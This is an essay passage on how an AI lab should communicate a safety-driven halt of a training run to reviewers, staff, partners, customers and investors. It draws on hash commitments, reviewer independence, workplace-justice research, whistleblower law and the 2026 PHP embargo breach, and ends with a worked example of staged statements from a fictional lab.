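On the day of a halt, a hash gives outsiders almost no evidence that the danger is real. The lab could have hashed a mistaken report, a description of a trivial bug or a blank page, and nobody can tell the difference until it shares the file. The hash only makes lying riskier, because the lab will later have to publish the document or explain why it won't.

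A dishonest lab could also commit to several conflicting reports. It might publish one code for a report that a model is dangerous and another for a report that the alarm was false, then open whichever later looks better. To rule this out, the lab should number its commitments and promise to open all of them. Outsiders could easily keep count and would notice if a report stayed unopened.

Two practical problems are easier to solve. One paragraph of a document may stay dangerous for years, so the lab should compute a separate code for each part and release the safe parts first. Hash functions also sometimes fail. In 2004, researchers showed they could make two different files with the same code under MD5, a function then in wide use. Outsiders might worry that a lab whose unreleased models are unusually good at cryptography could do the same with a newer function. The lab can address this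 by publishing codes from two unrelated functions, since it would then have to defeat both at once.

A hash works best when an independent reviewer also reads the report. If METR read it and confirmed its hash, outsiders would know immediately that the report existed and that METR had found it credible. Once the report was released, perhaps years later, they could check METR's judgement as well as the lab's.

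### When reviewers cannot speak freely

Even an honest reviewer is much less useful if they need the lab's permission to publish. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a lab's reason for a halt is sound, and a reviewer endorses 90% of sound reasons and 20% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement should raise the outsiders' estimate to about 82%.

Now suppose the lab can secretly consult three such reviewers and publish only a favourable report. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, at least one will endorse an unsound reason about 49% of the time. A published endorsement should then raise belief that the reason is sound to only about 67%. The public therefore needs to know who every reviewer is before the reviews begin.

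Reviewers also need the right to describe the limits of their reviews. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. METR used the same right in November to say that most of its best evidence was missing from its short public account. Without that notice, readers might have taken the account for the whole case.

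According to Soghoian, the experts who knew about the encryption weaknesses in December had no such right because they were sworn to secrecy. Experts in that position cannot reassure or warn anyone, so the public learns nothing from the fact that they have seen the evidence.

#### What a fixed date adds

If a lab announces a review date in advance, outsiders can learn something from a missing report. In the single-reviewer example, a lab that can block an unfavourable report might promise to publish a report by 1 March. If none appears, outsiders' confidence that the lab's reason was sound should fall from 50% to about 11%. If they didn't know a report was due, they wouldn't notice its absence, and the lab would lose nothing by blocking it.

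A deadline for reviewing redactions also puts pressure on a lab to justify them. White told Byrne's committee that withholding METR's evidence was a trade-off that Anthropic would "continue to assess", but gave no date. Anthropic could instead promise that METR will review each redaction in six months and say publicly which ones it still considers justified. Information about how fast a lab was working in October 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors by then.

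The reviewer should report on the scheduled date even if the evidence is still dangerous to reveal. A statement such as "The repair is unfinished, we still support the decision, and we will report again on 1 June" reveals very little, and when reports follow a regular schedule, the appearance of one is not a clue. A sudden halt will often fall between two report dates, and a full review could take weeks. An embedded reviewer could still confirm within a day that the test result exists and that the lab has described it accurately. The next scheduled report could then address whether the halt was necessary.

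## What should staff, partners and the public each be told, and when?

A lab's engineers will notice within minutes that a training run has stopped, while an outside reviewer may need a day to confirm the basic facts of the halt. The engineers can leak the news, resign, or refuse to carry out the decision, so an oversight body should plan what to tell them first.

### What staff need to hear

The best field evidence comes from *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), which studied three factories in the American Midwest owned by the same company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the factories instead of laying anyone off.

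At one factory, the company president met the workers for about 90 minutes, showed them charts of the company's cash flow, apologised repeatedly and spent an hour answering their questions. At the other, a vice president met the workers for about 15 minutes, did not apologise, and offered to answer "one or two questions" before leaving to catch a plane. Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that the company could not account for.

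| During the ten weeks | Full explanation | Poor explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stock | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Twelve people, almost a quarter of the factory's workers, resigned after the poor explanation. Both groups had heard that the company had lost contracts and that the cut would last ten weeks, but the workers who got the poor explanation were not given the evidence, the apology or the time for questions. A lab can offer an apology and an hour of questions without revealing anything hazardous.

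A lab may also be able to offer some evidence. The president's charts were so sensitive that the company would not let Greenberg publish the figures, but the workers saw them. A lab could similarly show engineers a test score at a meeting without handing out copies.

Greenberg studied only one factory of each kind, so some other difference between the factories might explain part of the result. The explanations also differed in several ways, including the speaker's rank, and Greenberg could not tell which difference mattered most.

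Later research supports this. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they reacted to it, especially when the outcome was bad. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, employees were about 43% less likely to retaliate if they got an adequate explanation, while an inadequate one might be worse than none. Bobocel and Zdaniuk explain in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (2005) that "retaliation" here includes anger and stress as well as theft and complaints. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of how many leaks a lab would prevent.

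The studies that Shaw, Wild and Colquitt combined are also old, dating from 1986 to 2001. Bobocel and Zdaniuk add that researchers studying real workplaces usually asked employees whether they thought an explanation was adequate. Employees who already trusted their managers may have been more likely to say yes, which would make explanations look more effective than they are.

#### Excuses and justifications

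Shaw, Wild and Colquitt found that excuses worked better than justifications. In this research, an excuse admits that something bad happened but denies responsibility for it, often by saying there was no alternative. A justification accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right.

A safety committee that chooses to halt a model has to justify its choice. If the lab's safety framework requires a halt at a certain threshold, the committee can truthfully say that it had no alternative, which is closer to an excuse than a justification. This is another advantage of precise thresholds. If the framework says only that the committee "may consider" a pause, the committee should not claim that it had no choice, because the lab's engineers can read the framework.

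Staff will also notice who bears the losses from the decision. In a press release from UC Santa Barbara, the economist Gary Charness advised managers to make sure employees see them "sharing the pain, not profiting from employees' losses". If a halt is likely to lower the value of employees' shares, executives should accept at least the same restrictions on selling as everyone else.

### Who inside the lab should know the details?

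A lab can limit leaks by dividing its staff into tiers according to what they need to know.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | Testers who saw the result, the committee, a few security staff | The test questions and the model's answers |
| Operations | Engineers who stop the run, lawyers, press officers | Which run, which threshold, and what to do |
| Everyone else | All other employees | The decision, the rule behind it, its effect on their work, and when they will hear more |

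Tiered disclosure can also make a workplace more dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, recalled that workers at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge were storing material in amounts that could have started a nuclear reaction. Secrecy rules had kept them from learning of the danger, and the plant became safer only after Feynman persuaded officials to let him explain it. An engineer who does not know why a model is dangerous could similarly copy its files to a poorly protected server.

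The damage to trust is harder to measure. People in the lowest tier have to guess at the evidence, and they may resent colleagues who know more. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, it gave employees almost no reasons, and nearly all of the staff threatened to leave.

A lab can reduce this drawback by assigning tiers by job, so that nobody can suspect the committee of confiding only in its friends. It could also let the affected team choose one of its members to read the full evidence and tell the others whether the halt seems justified. The team would then hear from someone it already trusts, but one more person could leak the evidence.

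#### What a confidentiality order cannot forbid

A lab that orders employees to stay silent cannot lawfully stop them from telling anyone at all. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models may not prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

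The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover telling a journalist. Other laws protect more people in some situations. For instance, American companies cannot use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC.

A lab should therefore write these exceptions into the order. Without them, the order could be illegal, and a worried employee who thinks that every outside conversation is forbidden may decide that talking to a reporter is no riskier than talking to a regulator. The lab should also tell staff how to send hazardous details to officials securely, since an employee might otherwise put them in an ordinary email.

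### Telling partners early

Partners sometimes have to act before the public knows. Software companies handle this with an embargo, in which people told early agree to stay silent until a set time. They need one because a repair reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one. Everybody should therefore get the repair at the same moment.

Two flaws that researchers found in PHP in 2026 show how this works and how it fails. About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language, and the flaws could let a stranger run programs on a website's server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same underlying problem on 11 August. The fixes came out 71 days later, on 21 October.

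Part of the delay came from the number of organisations involved. PHP's developers publish source code, and other groups turn it into the packages that people install. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the developers had to work with those groups, with large cloud hosts, and with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. Close to 100 organisations were eventually working to the same date, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation.

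Every organisation that was told had a job to do, but each also added to the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 organisations and 39% with 100.

### How the PHP embargo broke

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | A user posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News | Their catalogue numbers, severity and the affected versions |
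| By that evening | A video that Calif had published by mistake was circulating | More about how the attack worked |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard published repaired versions | The repair itself, in a form that experts could analyse |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers released the repairs, a day earlier than planned | Full technical details |

The forum user, petecooper, apologised and said they had not known about any embargo. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, they explain that they wanted to warn people who expected PHP's usual four-week release cycle. Somebody had passed on the news without the embargo terms. A lab can make this less likely by putting the terms, including the exact end time, in the same message as the news.

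Chainguard knew the embargo terms and released its versions anyway. Barnes (2026) reports both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Dan Lorenc, the company's chief executive, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks, that embargo guidelines allow early release in that case, and that Chainguard told the group immediately. Adermann replied that attackers had only been probing, that nobody had confirmed a working attack, and that Chainguard had not consulted PHP's team.

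*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post. But the PHP Foundation had found no working attack by the time it released the patches.

Lorenc's best argument was that an attacker would need little help to find the flaw. On 16 October a researcher told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and that night its staff found the flaw by giving an advanced AI model a basic prompt. This was a good reason to ask everyone to release sooner, but a weak justification for Chainguard releasing alone, because most PHP users depended on other suppliers. Although Chainguard offered its repaired versions to anybody, those users stayed exposed for six more hours while attackers could study the repair.

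Labs should take two precautions in light of this dispute. An embargo agreement should name one person who can end the embargo early and define the evidence that would justify doing so, so that partners don't have to argue about whether probing counts as an attack. Labs should also avoid giving partners even a vague hint until those partners have work to do, because an AI model can now find a flaw when given only the program's name.

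When a lab halts a training run, its partners usually have nothing to repair, so the lab can tell one or two of them a few hours ahead rather than a hundred of them weeks ahead.

### What customers need in order to act

PHP users lost time on 21 October because they lacked practical information. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had worked.

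An AI lab that withdraws a model should answer the equivalent questions in its first message to customers:

- **Scope.** Which models are affected, using the names that appear in customers' own software? Do customers need to recheck earlier answers?
- **Dates.** When will access end, and when will the lab say more?
- **A substitute.** Which model should they use instead, what does it do worse, and how can they confirm that the switch has worked?

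Some customers will not be able to use the main fix. PHP's developers no longer support versions older than 8.2, and *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running unsupported versions. The developers therefore helped others adapt the fix for some unsupported versions and recommended turning off a feature that tracks file uploads. Such advice can hint at where a flaw is, but the developers gave it with the fix, which revealed more.

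#### Why investors should hear at the same time as everyone else

Regulation FD is meant to prevent investors who learn about a halt early from selling shares to people who do not know about it. If an executive of a listed lab accidentally tips off a shareholder, the company must publish the news within 24 hours or before the next trading day begins, whichever is later.

Employees and suppliers who hear early can also break the law by trading on the news. The lab should warn them of this in writing and ask its lawyers when the trading restriction can end, because staff may still have inside information after a public announcement.

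### A worked example

Imagine a Nasdaq-listed lab called Ostler. On a Tuesday, an unreleased model crosses the biological capability threshold in Ostler's published safety framework. The framework requires a halt, and the safety committee votes for one at 2:00 pm New York time.

| Time | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2:00 pm | The engineers running the training | An order to stop and to lock away the model's files |
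| 2:30 pm | Government evaluators and an independent reviewer | The full result, through a secure channel |
| 2:45 pm | The company that supplies Ostler's computers | The partner notice |
| 4:05 pm | All staff | The staff note, followed by a meeting at 4:30 |
| 4:15 pm | The public, customers and investors | The holding statement |
| Wednesday 4:30 pm | Everyone | A fuller public statement |

Ostler locks away the files before it tells anyone outside, because the announcement will make them more attractive to thieves. It waits until Nasdaq's main session closes at 4:00 pm so that investors have the evening to read the news, although some trading continues after hours. Staff hear only ten minutes before the public, because thousands of people can't keep a secret for much longer than that.

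#### Partner notice, Tuesday 2:45 pm

The supplier can see that its machines have gone quiet, and it has already signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Sentence | What the supplier learns | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|
| "We stopped our largest training run today and will not restart it this week." | Its machines will be idle | Something serious may have happened |
| "Your equipment did not cause this, and you do not need to change anything." | It need not look for a fault | The reason lies with Ostler |
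| "Please keep our machines reserved. We will update you by noon on Friday." | How to plan the week | Ostler may resume |
| "Keep this within your operations team until we announce it at 4:15 pm, and do not trade our shares." | The terms of the embargo | News is coming at 4:15 pm |

Ostler gives the supplier no reason for the halt, because the supplier can do its job without one.

#### Staff note, Tuesday 4:05 pm

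| Sentence | What staff learn | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|
| "At 2 pm the safety committee halted our largest training run because a test result crossed our biological capability threshold." | Who decided, and why | The model may be worth stealing |
| "Our safety framework requires a halt at that level, so this is not a judgement on the training team's work." | The committee had no alternative and does not blame the team | Nothing new, because the framework is public |
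| "We are sorry to interrupt months of work. Nobody will lose pay or a job because of the halt." | Management regrets the harm and has limited it | Nothing useful |
| "Only people who need the test materials will see them, but the training team can choose a colleague to read them." | Why they cannot see the evidence, and who can check it | Some employees have the materials and could be targets |
| "Please keep internal details confidential and do not trade our shares. You may still report concerns to any authority the law allows." | Their duties and their rights | Nothing useful |
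| "The committee's chair will answer questions at 4:30 and stay until you run out." | They can challenge the decision | Nothing useful |

The chair should not plan to catch a plane.

#### Holding statement, Tuesday 4:15 pm

| Sentence | What the public learns | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Ostler's safety committee today halted the training of an unreleased model." | What happened, and who decided | A partly trained model exists |
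| "A test result crossed the biological capability threshold in our safety framework, which requires a halt." | The rule and the kind of danger | The model may have a dangerous ability |
| "We are checking the result and do not yet know whether it is correct." | The halt could be a false alarm | The ability may not be real |
| "No customer has used this model, and our current products are running normally." | Customers need do nothing | Getting the model would require a theft |
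| "We will not publish the test questions or the model's answers, because they could help someone cause serious harm." | What Ostler is withholding, and why | The answers may be useful |
| "We will say more by 4:30 pm tomorrow." | When to look again | Nothing useful |

Ostler could reveal slightly less by leaving out the word "biological", but its framework has only a few thresholds, so people would guess which one was involved. Some would wrongly guess that the model had broken into a computer system or escaped. Thieves would learn from the word what the model might be good for, which is a drawback, but they would learn nothing about how to cause harm.

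Ostler also avoids claiming that its current products are safe. At 4:15 pm they are running, but nobody has given them the same test yet.

#### Public statement, Wednesday 4:30 pm

| Sentence | What the public learns | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|
| "We repeated the test and got a similar result, so the halt will last at least 30 days." | A single faulty run is unlikely to explain the result | The ability is probably real |
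| "None of the models that customers use crossed the threshold on the same test." | Customers can carry on | The current products would help less |
| "An independent reviewer has seen the full results and is publishing its own assessment today." | Where to find a second opinion | The reviewer also has sensitive material |
| "The committee voted 5 to 0, and government evaluators have the full results." | How the decision was made, and that officials can check it | Nothing useful |
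| "We will resume only when our safeguards meet the standard in our framework and the reviewer confirms it." | The condition for restarting | Ostler may eventually finish the model |
| "We will report again in 30 days, whatever we have found." | When to expect news | Nothing useful |

If the second test had contradicted the first, Ostler would have opened with that instead. The real statement would also name the reviewer.

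### Making the versions agree

Somebody will forward the staff note to a reporter, and the supplier will read the public statement, so Ostler should write the holding statement first and base the other messages on it. Ostler can leave facts out of a message, but it must not contradict them. Ostler gave the supplier no reason at 2:45 pm and a true one at 4:15 pm, so the supplier has little to complain about. If Ostler had first said that the run had stopped for maintenance, the supplier would have caught the lab in a lie 90 minutes later.

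One person should also read all the messages together, because readers can combine details from different messages. Suppose the staff note mentioned "the test we added in May" and the public statement named the university that designed Ostler's tests. Either fact alone might be harmless, but anyone who saw both could look up what the university published in May and identify the test. Neither audience needs to know when Ostler added the test, so the lab should cut the date.

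### When a leak comes first

Suppose a reporter calls Ostler at 3:10 pm and asks whether its model "can build a bioweapon". The lab should bring its schedule forward and publish its prepared holding statement. Because the market is still open, Ostler has to call Nasdaq first, and the exchange may suspend trading. Ostler should send the staff note at the same time as the statement and tell the supplier the embargo is over.

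PHP's developers responded similarly to their leak. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they confirmed the flaws, gave an exact time for the fixes, and corrected the claim that the flaws had the maximum severity score. They also reserved the right to release the fixes sooner if attacks began. British and EU cybersecurity agencies told organisations to prepare. The developers could not publish everything right away because other groups were still preparing the patched packages. Ostler has no fix to wait for, so it gains almost nothing by waiting until 4:15 pm.

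The lab should keep to its prepared statement rather than rewrite it to answer the reporter's wording. The statement already gives the threshold, the uncertainty and the time of the next update. Saying that the model "cannot build a bioweapon" would invite questions about what it can do, and Ostler may not know after an hour of checking whether the denial is true.

If the leak includes hazardous details, Ostler should neither confirm nor correct them, since a correction would give attackers better information. It can quietly ask websites to remove the material but should not rely on this. Calif deleted its PHP video, but Greig reports that copies kept circulating and sped up attempts to build an attack. Ostler should immediately tell the government evaluators what has leaked, so they can warn anyone able to prepare.

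Ostler should also avoid announcing a hunt for the leaker that afternoon. The source may have been the supplier, or someone who heard the news second-hand and, like petecooper, did not know about an embargo. Or an employee may have made a lawful report to an official who then talked to the press. Threatening that employee could break the law, and would frighten the colleagues whose questions the chair has just promised to answer.
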